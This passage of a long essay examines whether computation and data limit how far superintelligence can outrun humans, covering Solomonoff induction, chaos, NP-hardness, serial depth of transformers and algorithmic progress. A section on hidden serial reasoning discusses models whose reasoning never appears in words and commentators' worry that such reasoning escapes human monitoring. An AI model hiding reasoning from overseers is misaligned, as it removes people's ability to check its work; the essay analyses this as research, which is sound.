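Yudkowsky also thinks Einstein needed surprisingly little data. *Einstein's Speed* imagines another Earth where physicists patch Newton's theory with correction after correction. When they finally find general relativity, they insist nobody could have worked it out from Mercury's orbit alone. The story is a good warning against assuming that the historical route was the shortest one. But Einstein also knew two centuries of physics, including the laws of electromagnetism, so we can't infer from his example what a mind could do with only an apple. OMN suspects in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that even the critics overestimate how far three images would narrow the possibilities.

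### The best possible predictor

Yudkowsky's ceiling is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It comes close to what OMN calls maximum inference, because it ignores how much computation it requires.

The method considers every program whose output matches the data so far and gives each a weight of 2<sup>−*length*</sup>, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that this weight is the chance of writing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that predict 1. If the only programs left were a 10-bit one that predicted 1 and a 13-bit one that predicted 0, that probability would be 8/9. An equivalent version uses programs that output probabilities, so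 it also covers processes that involve chance.

Solomonoff proved that this method makes only a limited amount of error, even over an infinite sequence. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the bound as

expected sum of (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) × *K*

where *p* is the method's probability that the next bit is 1, *q* is the true probability, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. Some versions add a constant that depends on the programming language.

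If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most about 347. Each time the method's probability is off by 0.1 or more, it adds at least 0.01 to that total, so this can happen at most about 35,000 times on average. That is less than half a percent of the predictions in a megabyte of data.

The bound exists because the right program starts with at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup> of the total weight. Whenever the vote is wrong about the probabilities, the right program tends to predict better than the others, and its share grows. A share can't exceed 1, so it can double at most *K* times overall, which limits the total error.

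When the process involves no chance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the total number of wrong guesses at no more than about 1.4 times the program's length, or roughly 1,400 for a 1,000-bit program. No method could do much better in every case. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, records the results, and follows them with zeros forever. A program of slightly more than 1,000 bits can produce this sequence, and any mind would guess about 500 of the flips wrong.

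For a webcam, however, the bound may be very loose. The true process has to account for everything in the picture, including the curtains, so *K* could be enormous even if the viewer's question is simple. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. A program that generates realistic films would be very long, but the rule for classifying them is short. They prove that the total squared error on the classifications alone has a limit that depends on the length of the rule, not the complexity of the films, so irrelevant detail doesn't have to make an easy question hard to learn. The limit grows slightly faster than the cube of the rule's length, and it holds only for rules that a computer can apply within a fixed time.

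Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because calculating its weights exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed data. Some programs run for a very long time before they output anything and others run forever, and Turing's proof rules out any general method for telling them apart. A computer can get closer to the exact weights by running more programs for longer, but there is no general way to calculate how far off it still is.

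Even finding one good program can be impossible in practice. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, points out that the time needed to search for a program roughly doubles with each bit of its length. Lloyd has estimated that the universe has performed no more than 10<sup>120</sup> operations. A search of that size would be certain to find a program only if it were no longer than about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. If general relativity takes even 100 bytes, a superintelligence that started with no knowledge couldn't count on finding it by trying every program, though it might reach it through a series of smaller discoveries. This supports OMN's view that the order of learning matters.

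### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster needs far more precise measurements to predict slightly further ahead. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates this effect for a ball bouncing between three round posts. Each post has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between posts is 5 centimetres.

If two balls approach a post on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit the curved surface at slightly different angles, and the bounce doubles the difference. The distance between them grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5, by the time they reach the next post. An error the width of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a post, so one ball could hit the middle of the post while the other missed it.

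Predicting each further bounce requires a measurement five times as precise, or about 2.3 more bits, regardless of how many bits the forecaster already has. A launch measured to within a millimetre is predictable for about two bounces, and one measured to within a thousandth of a millimetre for about six.

Heninger says that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems too strict. For a typical 80-gram pinball, the uncertainty principle would allow a precision of around 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, although nobody knows how to achieve that with a ball made of atoms. But ten million times more precision would extend the forecast only from 12 bounces to 22, so the general point still holds.

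A forecaster who can't predict the exact path of a chaotic motion may still be able to predict its statistics, according to AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball essay. For example, someone might be able to estimate how often balls escape after three bounces without knowing which ones will.

The most common reply is that a mind often doesn't need to predict a system to control it. Professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it, avoiding the parts of the table where it bounces around. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* says that these players can keep a ball in play for days. Another commenter points out that engineers confine the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors by reacting to it very quickly, even though they can't predict it far ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*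 gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright when vibrated fast enough.

The same arithmetic shows why quick corrections work. Suppose a camera locates the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet nudges it back on course. The error grows to only half a millimetre before the next correction, so the magnet could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely. The camera still has to supply at least 2.3 bits per bounce to cancel the growth of the error, but it can do so with many ordinary measurements instead of one impossibly precise one.

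This works only for a system that the mind can keep observing and influencing. Someone who has to say today whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month can't adjust the weather in the meantime. So chaos limits some abilities, but *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that it doesn't cap a mind's abilities just above the human level. Humans live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work. Anyone who claims that a cleverer mind would gain little would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns.

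### Children and language models

A child probably hears about 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words. That is about 270,000 times as many.

If we count raw data instead, the child receives more than the model. At a billion bits per second, the senses gather more than 10<sup>17</sup> bits over 13 years of waking life. Qwen3's training text comes to less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits, even at 17 bits per token. But most of what the senses gather can't be necessary for learning to talk, since children born blind also learn to talk. For language, the number of words is probably a better guide than the number of bits.

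The comparison still favors the child in some ways. The model learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and much law and medicine, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. A child can also ask questions and experiment, and starts with whatever evidence natural selection has built into the genome. These differences could explain part of the factor of 270,000, but nobody knows how much.

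Even so, present language models are probably not close to the data ceiling for ordinary conversation, because a learner with a human brain and a human childhood needs only 100 million words. We don't know whether a better learner with the same start could manage with one million, so we can't estimate from this comparison how far the child is from the ceiling.

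## Whether reasoning can be shortened, approximated or run in parallel

A mind with all the evidence it needs still has to work out what follows from it. For some problems, this work grows so quickly with the problem's size that several writers expect even a far better mind to achieve only a little more than people do. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

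A round trip through ten cities has 181,440 possible routes, which a computer can check in an instant. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which would take two years to check at a billion per second, and 25 cities would take almost ten million years. Better methods rule out most routes without checking them. But even with the best known method that always finds the shortest route, the work can roughly double with each extra city.

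This problem is NP-hard, like that of choosing medical tests. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check, such as filling in a giant sudoku. A method counts as fast if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. The common view that no fast method exists is still unproved. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems limit every mind, however clever.

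### Naam's sum

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam applied this kind of reasoning to minds that design other minds. He noted that even the fastest approximate methods for modelling molecules take four times the work for twice as many atoms. He supposed that intelligence might be similar, so that designing a mind of level *n* takes an effort of *n*<sup>2</sup>. In the version he published in 2014, a mind of level 2 can put in an effort of 2, which is enough to design a mind of level √2, or 1.41, about 70% of the designer's level.

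This can't be right as it stands, because the mind could copy itself and get 100%. Naam later revised the calculation, and the new figures follow if each mind has the same amount of time and puts in effort in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose a team at level 1 builds an AI at level 2, which takes an effort of 4, the square of its level. The AI can put in twice as much effort as the team, or 8, and so design a successor at level √8, or 2.83, which is about 40% better. That successor can put in 11.3 and reach level 3.36, which is 19% better. The gains keep shrinking, and no later AI reaches level 4.

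The ceiling at level 4 depends on each mind designing its successor from scratch. Suppose each mind can instead build on the existing design and supply only the extra effort. Going from level 2 to level 3 then takes 9 − 4 = 5 units, and going from level 10 to level 11 takes 121 − 100 = 21 units, or 4.2 times as much. But a mind between levels 10 and 11 also puts in effort about 4.2 times as fast as one between levels 2 and 3, so both improvements take the same time. Intelligence would then rise at a steady pace with no ceiling, though it would not explode.

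Naam also uses Intel as an example. The company had tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors, which then helped to design the next ones, yet the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. This is fair evidence against a sudden takeoff. It doesn't fit the revised sum very well, though, because chips doubled in power many times. (Intel also kept increasing its research effort, so it isn't a clean test of either.)

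### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the general argument as a chain of premises, which go roughly like this:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when it is small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
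5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five were true, even an AI better than any person would change little. Gwern considers each of them questionable or false.

Premise 1 is flawed because NP-hardness concerns methods that find the exact best answer every time, even in the worst case. Typical cases are often much easier. Programmers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 points, and planning software has solved problems with about 1.5 million yes-or-no variables and over 140 million constraints.

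An almost perfect answer is also usually good enough. By 2007, researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. They knew this without finding the shortest tour because they had calculated a length that no tour could be shorter than. On a 10,000-kilometre trip, that error would add less than five kilometres. Approximation doesn't always work so well, since even guaranteeing a rough answer to the problem of choosing medical tests can be NP-hard.

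Sometimes an agent can avoid the hard problem. A warehouse owner who can't build a robot with good eyesight can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. AlphaFold learned patterns in protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a problem that had stayed hard despite trillions of times more computing power.

Gwern disputes premise 3, arguing that two agents can face the same steep growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in what they can do, because one has faster hardware, better-written programs or more computers. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, an agent with a million times more computing power can handle problems a thousand times larger. If the work doubles with each city added to a route, the same agent can add only about 20 cities. Gwern's reply is therefore strong against Naam's calculation, but it is weak for exponential problems,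 where a better approximation helps more than a bigger computer.

Premises 4 and 5 fail whenever small advantages have large effects. The chess program Komodo's 2016 rating implies an expected score of about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also points out that brains show diminishing returns. A cat has almost 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Yet humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and that difference was enough for them to take over most of the planet.

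The argument does work for problems that people have deliberately made hard. Good encryption is hard to break in typical cases, and an almost correct key is useless. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Even if each attempt took one operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit, would need an average of 10<sup>26</sup> seconds to find the key by trial and error. That is about 250 million times the age of the universe.

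A commenter under *10 quick takes about AGI* agrees that a superintelligence might be unable to break some codes, but doubts that this would matter much in practice. Intelligence agencies already get around strong encryption by stealing keys or tampering with hardware. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that a limit on solving NP-hard problems might apply to brains as much as to computers. A machine could surpass people just by having better imperfect methods than ours.

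Naam may still be right that each improvement in AI takes more effort than the last. But we can't infer how much more from NP-hardness, and his *n*<sup>2</sup> came only from an analogy with chemistry.

### Is there always a fastest method?

Computer scientists have proved some limits on deduction without assuming that P ≠ NP. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, implies that for any reasonable limit on the number of steps, some problem can't be solved within that limit but can be solved with enough extra steps.

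Suppose somebody claims to have a predictor that can work out any program's answer in a thousandth of the time the program would take. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. Given a long enough time limit, this program would finish well within it, and the predictor would be wrong. Wolpert's question about the red light uses the same trick, but here it rules out a universal shortcut for deduction.

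The theorem also has consequences for less artificial problems. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on an *n*-by-*n* board requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. Their result doesn't establish how hard chess is on the usual eight-by-eight board, where AlphaZero plays better than any human without playing perfectly. The theorem limits the number of steps, not how quickly a machine performs them, so a faster machine can still reach the answer sooner.

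If the starting assumptions are fixed, every deduction has a smallest number of steps, so a clever enough mind would eventually have no room to improve. But in 1936, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a stronger theory, meaning one with more axioms or more powerful rules, can make some proofs enormously shorter.

Adding an axiom can greatly shorten some proofs. One example is the statement "this statement has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> symbols". If it had such a proof, it would be false, so if arithmetic proves only true statements, this one is true. That argument takes a few lines, but arithmetic can't prove the assumption it relies on. Ordinary arithmetic can still prove the statement by checking every shorter string of symbols, but the proof would need at least 10<sup>100</sup> symbols. With the assumption as a new axiom, a page or so would be enough.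 For any computable function f, some theorem of ordinary arithmetic has a proof of length n with the new axiom but none shorter than f(n) without it.

There is no fixed limit on how much a new axiom can shorten proofs. But a mind needs a good reason to trust the axiom, because a false one could give quick proofs of false statements. Many theorems may have no shorter proof even with the new axiom, and a short proof can still take a long time to find.

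Some problems have no fastest method, even if the assumptions stay the same. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that certain problems have an endless series of faster and faster programs. On inputs of a certain size, for example, program A might take a trillion steps, program B a million and program C a thousand. Program D might be faster than C only on larger inputs, so for any particular input the improvements eventually run out.

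Blum's theorem is compatible with the earlier argument that a computer with fixed memory must have a best program, because the theorem only rules out a program that is best for inputs of every size, and it applies only to special problems that Blum constructed. He also showed that no general procedure can turn a program into a much faster one, so a mind could know that a faster method exists and have no reliable way to find it.

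In 1973, Leonid Levin described a single search method for problems whose answers can be checked quickly, such as sudoku. For any such problem, it is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. It runs every possible program at once and checks each one's output. A program *k* bits long gets about 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of the computing time.

Levin's search gives a 20-bit program about a millionth of the running time, so if that program could solve a puzzle in one second, the search would take around 12 days. This slowdown factor stays the same for larger puzzles, which is why computer scientists consider the method optimal. But useful programs are rarely that short. For a program of 1,000 bits, or only 125 bytes, the factor is about 10<sup>301</sup>, far more than the 10<sup>120</sup> operations that Lloyd estimated the whole universe has performed so far.

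A mind with the right knowledge could make this constant much smaller. If it gave the right program a thousandth of the running time, the search would take only a thousand times as long as the program. Levin's method is optimal in theory, but it leaves almost unlimited room for one reasoner to guess better than another which methods to try. This agrees with OMN's emphasis on what a mind already knows.

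### Steps that have to wait

More processors let a mind try more methods at once, but some steps can't begin until others have finished. Serial depth is the number of steps a mind must do one after another, however many processors it has.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967 how this limits the gain from extra processors. If a fraction *s* of a job has to run in order and the rest divides evenly among *N* processors, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

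1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5% of it has to run in order. A hundred processors finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the whole job takes just under six hours, which is about 17 times faster. A thousand processors make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the work that has to run in order still takes five hours.

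A faster processor would shorten those five hours too, so Amdahl's law isn't a limit on speed in general. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people tend to use extra processors for larger jobs, where the serial part is often a smaller share. A better method can also reduce the serial part. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps in a row, but 512 processors can do it in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

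Some problems probably can't be solved faster by working on their parts in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sudoku. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each square may depend on the one filled in before it. Extra people then don't help, even if the total work is no greater than for many easy puzzles.

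The standard example is the problem of finding the final output of a circuit of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, from its inputs. Later gates use the outputs of earlier ones, and one computer can easily work through them in order. If a manageable number of processors working in parallel could always solve this problem quickly, they could do the same for every problem that one computer can solve quickly. Computer scientists call problems with this property P-complete. They generally believe that no fast parallel methods exist for them, but this is another unproved assumption.

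Even very simple rules can produce such problems. Rule 110 starts with a row of black and white cells and makes a new row by recolouring each cell according to its own colour and its two neighbours'. The rule has only eight cases, yet nobody knows how to predict a cell many rows later without working through most of the rows in between. Collisions between objects can be equally hard to predict, because an arrangement of billiard balls can carry out any computation.

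Liu and colleagues propose that planning, simulating physical systems and answering mathematical questions all need serial computation. They acknowledge that an approximate answer may be possible in parallel, and that their argument covers only the worst cases. A six-step school arithmetic problem, for example, has very little serial depth, even if longer problems of the same kind have much more.

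Bennett, who showed how computers could avoid erasing information, also suggested a way to measure how much computation is needed to produce an object. An object's logical depth is roughly the time it takes to compute it from its shortest description. A row of a million zeros has little depth, because a short program can print it quickly. A record of a million coin flips also has little depth, because its shortest description is practically the record itself. A table of perfect moves for chess endgames is probably deep, because it follows from a few short rules but only after a very long calculation.

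Bennett proved that a quick process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. A mind that wants the endgame table therefore has to do the long calculation or copy the table from someone who has done it. This is a more exact version of OMN's claim that somebody has to take the steps. But logical depth measures running time on one computer, and many computers might be able to share some of that work. We also have no general way to calculate logical depth, so we can't tell whether general relativity, for instance, is deep.

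### How many steps a language model can take

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed series of layers. A transformer does many calculations in parallel within each layer, but each layer needs the output of the one before. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated how many simple operations have to happen in a row to produce one token. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps.

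Google's Gemma 3 27B has a serial depth of at most 11,662 steps. The version with about one billion parameters has a depth of at most 4,490, so the bound is only about 2.6 times as high for 27 times the parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a slightly different count and found that no open model with written reasoning exceeded 17,000. Depth has generally grown slowly in recent years.

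If a neuron in the brain has about 1,000 inputs, adding them up by the same method takes ten steps. Gemma's 11,662 steps would then correspond to around a thousand neurons firing one after another, which would take a brain at least a second. A single token may therefore involve about as much serial thought as a person can do in a second or so. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of step are not really equivalent.

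A model with 96 layers does 96 rounds of work in one pass, whether a chain of dependent steps has 50 links or 5,000. Earlier researchers proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve an inherently serial problem at every size in one pass, assuming that its numbers have fixed precision and that it doesn't become impractically wide. A wide enough network could in principle store every answer in a table, but the table would grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

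Written reasoning, or "chain of thought", gets around this because the model reads each token it writes before producing the next one. The result from the last layer can then go back into the first. During training, a 96-layer model can process 32,768 tokens of existing text together in 96 rounds, but it needs 96 × 32,768 = 3,145,728 rounds to write that many tokens itself. A model that writes more for harder problems can in principle solve inherently serial problems.

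Liu and colleagues also proved two new theorems. The first is that for certain specially constructed decision problems, even choosing an approximately optimal action is inherently serial. The second concerns diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into an image or text. If the network doing the refining has a fixed depth and the output has a fixed size, the model can't solve inherently serial problems reliably, even with infinitely many refinements.

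This fits experiments in which a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 refinements as with 1,024. The theorem assumes a well-trained model and may not hold for outputs that grow with the problem. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), such a model can have up to 28.6 times the serial depth of its ordinary counterpart if we don't restart the count at each intermediate draft. That figure is an upper limit on consecutive steps and doesn't show that the model uses them well.

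### Long chains against many short ones

Liu and colleagues collected results from other researchers and ran no new experiments. In one result, a network controlling a simulated humanoid did better with eight layers of 256 units than with four layers of 4,096. In another, programs for the board game Hex played better when they searched more positions before each move. On four mathematics benchmarks, a single long chain of reasoning gave better results than a majority vote among several shorter chains with the same total length.

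These results suggest that depth helps, but they don't prove that the tasks are inherently serial. The Hex programs also did more total work, and a longer chain gives a model more chances to detect its mistakes.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Let Me Think!*. They proved that for certain problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short ones, and their tests on language models support this. A simplified version is a maze with 20 forks. A long attempt can go back after a mistake and try the other branch. An attempt only long enough to guess left or right at each fork succeeds about once in a million times, so a vote among 100 such attempts would almost certainly fail.

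*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks in which a model must carry out many simple steps without losing its place. Gemma 3 12B did slightly better when it took a vote among several quick answers, using as many tokens as it would have used for written reasoning, but it still did far worse than it did with reasoning.

Other tests favour parallel attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models a budget of 16,000 tokens and found about 22% higher accuracy from several separate attempts than from making a model keep thinking. Thinking longer sometimes made answers worse. A model that has already finished gains little from being told to continue, so this result shows that extra steps can be wasted, but it doesn't show that every task can do without them.

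Parallel attempts are also much quicker than one long chain. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that a small model could write 16 chains at once on a single chip in less than twice the time it needed for one. A single chain 16 times as long would take about 16 times as much time, because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next. This gives developers who need a quick answer a good reason to use parallel attempts, except on problems that no short attempt can solve.

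A model can also gain depth without writing anything, by sending its internal state through the same layers again. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) explains when this is faster than written reasoning. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 parts arranged in ten stages, and all the parts in a stage can be done at the same time. Written reasoning may have to do the 1,000 parts one by one, whereas a looped model can do a whole stage in each loop and finish in ten loops. If the 1,000 parts form a single chain, the looped model also needs 1,000 loops.

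OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a version of this called recurrent depth, so some of its reasoning never appears in words (Fortune, 2026). In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt says that Astra seems able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head", which he finds extremely concerning because people can't check reasoning they can't read. But the increase in depth may be modest so far. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

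Much larger increases are possible. If a model passed its unwritten state through the whole network 1,000 times before answering, its hidden serial depth would be about 1,000 times that of a single pass. It would not have to reduce each intermediate result to a word, but each pass could still start only after the previous one finished.

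## What more computation buys and what better algorithms buy

A mind can finish a long chain of steps sooner by taking more steps per second, which requires faster hardware, or by finding a method that needs fewer steps. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish while searching far fewer positions.

Better methods must eventually run out, according to the Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, a blog post from about December 2009. The post is unsigned, but its author is almost certainly J. Storrs Hall, the institute's president at the time, because a neighbouring post refers to *Beyond AI* as the writer's own book.

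Hall adapts the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. In Hall's version, the person runs a whole AI program by hand by flipping cards, which makes the program perhaps a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) times slower. The simulated mind can rewrite its program and use more cards without limit, but the person never flips them faster. Hall counts speed as part of intelligence and divides the room's intelligence by its operations per second. If better programs could raise this ratio forever, he argues, the room would eventually think at least as fast as a human. He considers that clearly impossible and concludes that the ratio must have an upper bound.

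This is right for a fixed task, though Hall doesn't explain why it is impossible. If the person flips one card per second and each card holds one word, reading a twenty-word question and writing a twenty-word answer takes at least 40 seconds, however good the program is. The person could save time with cards that each hold a whole question and its answer. But with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>60</sup> possible twenty-word strings, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. So the bound depends on how much a single operation can do, which physics limits.

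The argument works less well for the quality of thought. The room might keep learning to solve harder problems, taking a year or a century over each, without getting faster at easy ones. If every harder problem adds to its intelligence score, the ratio could keep rising. Hall also appeals to the intuition that every well-defined problem has a best algorithm, but Blum's theorem shows that this is false for some specially constructed problems.

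Hall's bound could also be extremely high. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and the room does one, the room would need a program 10<sup>15</sup> times as efficient as the brain to keep up with a person. Even a gain of 10<sup>10</sup>, the largest improvement on human learning that Davidson and Houlden allow for, would leave the room 100,000 times too slow. The argument therefore rules out a 10<sup>15</sup>-fold improvement but not a 10<sup>9</sup>-fold one.

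In the Foresight Institute post *Singularity and the codic cortex*, Hall points out that people already improve their own programming by learning new ideas, without changing their brains. For a few well-defined tasks, mathematicians can calculate how much more improvement is possible.

### How close algorithms are to their floors

A program that sorts *n* items by comparing two at a time has to identify the right order among *n*! possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> orders. The program therefore needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows roughly as *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons.

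Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, can need 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. Merge sort, which sorts each half of the list separately and then combines them, needs at most 18.95 million. That is only 2.5% above the minimum that any comparison-based method needs in the worst case, so even an unlimited intelligence could hardly improve on it.

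But this floor applies only to methods that compare items, and a limit on one kind of method may not apply to another. A teacher with a million exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each paper straight onto one of 101 piles, which takes a million steps and no comparisons.

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method repeatedly on smaller and smaller blocks of a large matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later mathematicians have lowered it to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries to fill in.

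If we ignore constant factors, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.37 reduces the work of multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by a factor of about 330, and lowering it from 2.37 to 2 would reduce the work by another factor of 30. However, the methods with the lowest exponents have such large constant factors that nobody uses them in practice.

Nobody has proved a useful minimum for the amount of computation that learning or reasoning requires. A learner has to read whatever data it uses, but that is a very weak requirement. Even for the travelling salesman problem, nobody has proved that finding the shortest route takes much more work than reading the list of distances. We therefore can't calculate how far AI algorithms are from the best possible ones, but we can measure how quickly they have been improving.

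### How fast AI algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early finding by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year.

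For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published systems in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. Over 2012 to 2023, they put the total gain at 22,000 times. (Spread evenly over eleven years, that would be about 2.5 times a year.)

Estimates of this kind credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in computation doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for workers and machines. An estimate that overstates how much computation helps will therefore understate how much algorithms help, and vice versa.

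In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and another group later put models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability. They estimated about sixfold progress a year, but with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress.

MIRI's December 2025 estimate is higher still, at 16 to 60 times a year. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. Catching up can be easier than going first because a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek did. So the estimate doesn't measure how quickly better algorithms would improve the best models.

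Compounded over three years, these estimates would multiply efficiency by 27 at a threefold annual gain, by 216 at a sixfold gain, and by 216,000 at a sixtyfold gain.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

To find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and removed modern features one at a time, such as newer ways of encoding word order or of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Most features each saved less than half the computation. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but a modern transformer was measured to be only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

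They could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even counting inventions they couldn't easily test themselves, such as better training data. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

They found most of the rest by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the computing budget, even if its design stays the same.

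The other gain that depends on scale came from a better rule for allocating computation. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to use most of any added computation for larger networks. DeepMind showed in 2022 that they should increase network size and the amount of data in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results for small models but different results for large ones.

At 2023 levels of computation, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. Switching to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the better rule for allocating computation contributes another 3.7. These multiply to about 1,300, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else they counted.

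Suppose every developer used the same transformer for five years and increased only its training budget. Algorithms would appear to improve every year if measured against an LSTM, but not if measured against the first of those transformers. The training budgets of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so part of the annual rate of algorithmic progress may reflect the growing advantage of an existing algorithm rather than the invention of new ones.

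In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues considered this possibility and judged the effect negligible. When they let the benefit of scale change over time in their equation, the fitted change was close to zero. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and scale in historical data. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the measured progress about tenfold.

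The controlled experiment avoids that problem, but its models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's largest. It also mainly tested network design, so it provides little evidence about gains from better data or reinforcement learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for a trend extrapolated that far.

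If the finding is right, effective compute is a less reliable measure than it looks, because it treats computation and algorithmic efficiency as independent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes the same assumption in its main estimate, which uses an equation of the form

capability = *k* × log(training computation) + *b*

and attributes all algorithmic progress to a rise in *b*. A rise in *b* saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. If better algorithms increase *k* instead, they save more at larger scales. Take *b* as zero and let *k* rise by a tenth. A model trained with 10<sup>20</sup> operations could then be matched with about 66 times less computation, and one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 190 times less.

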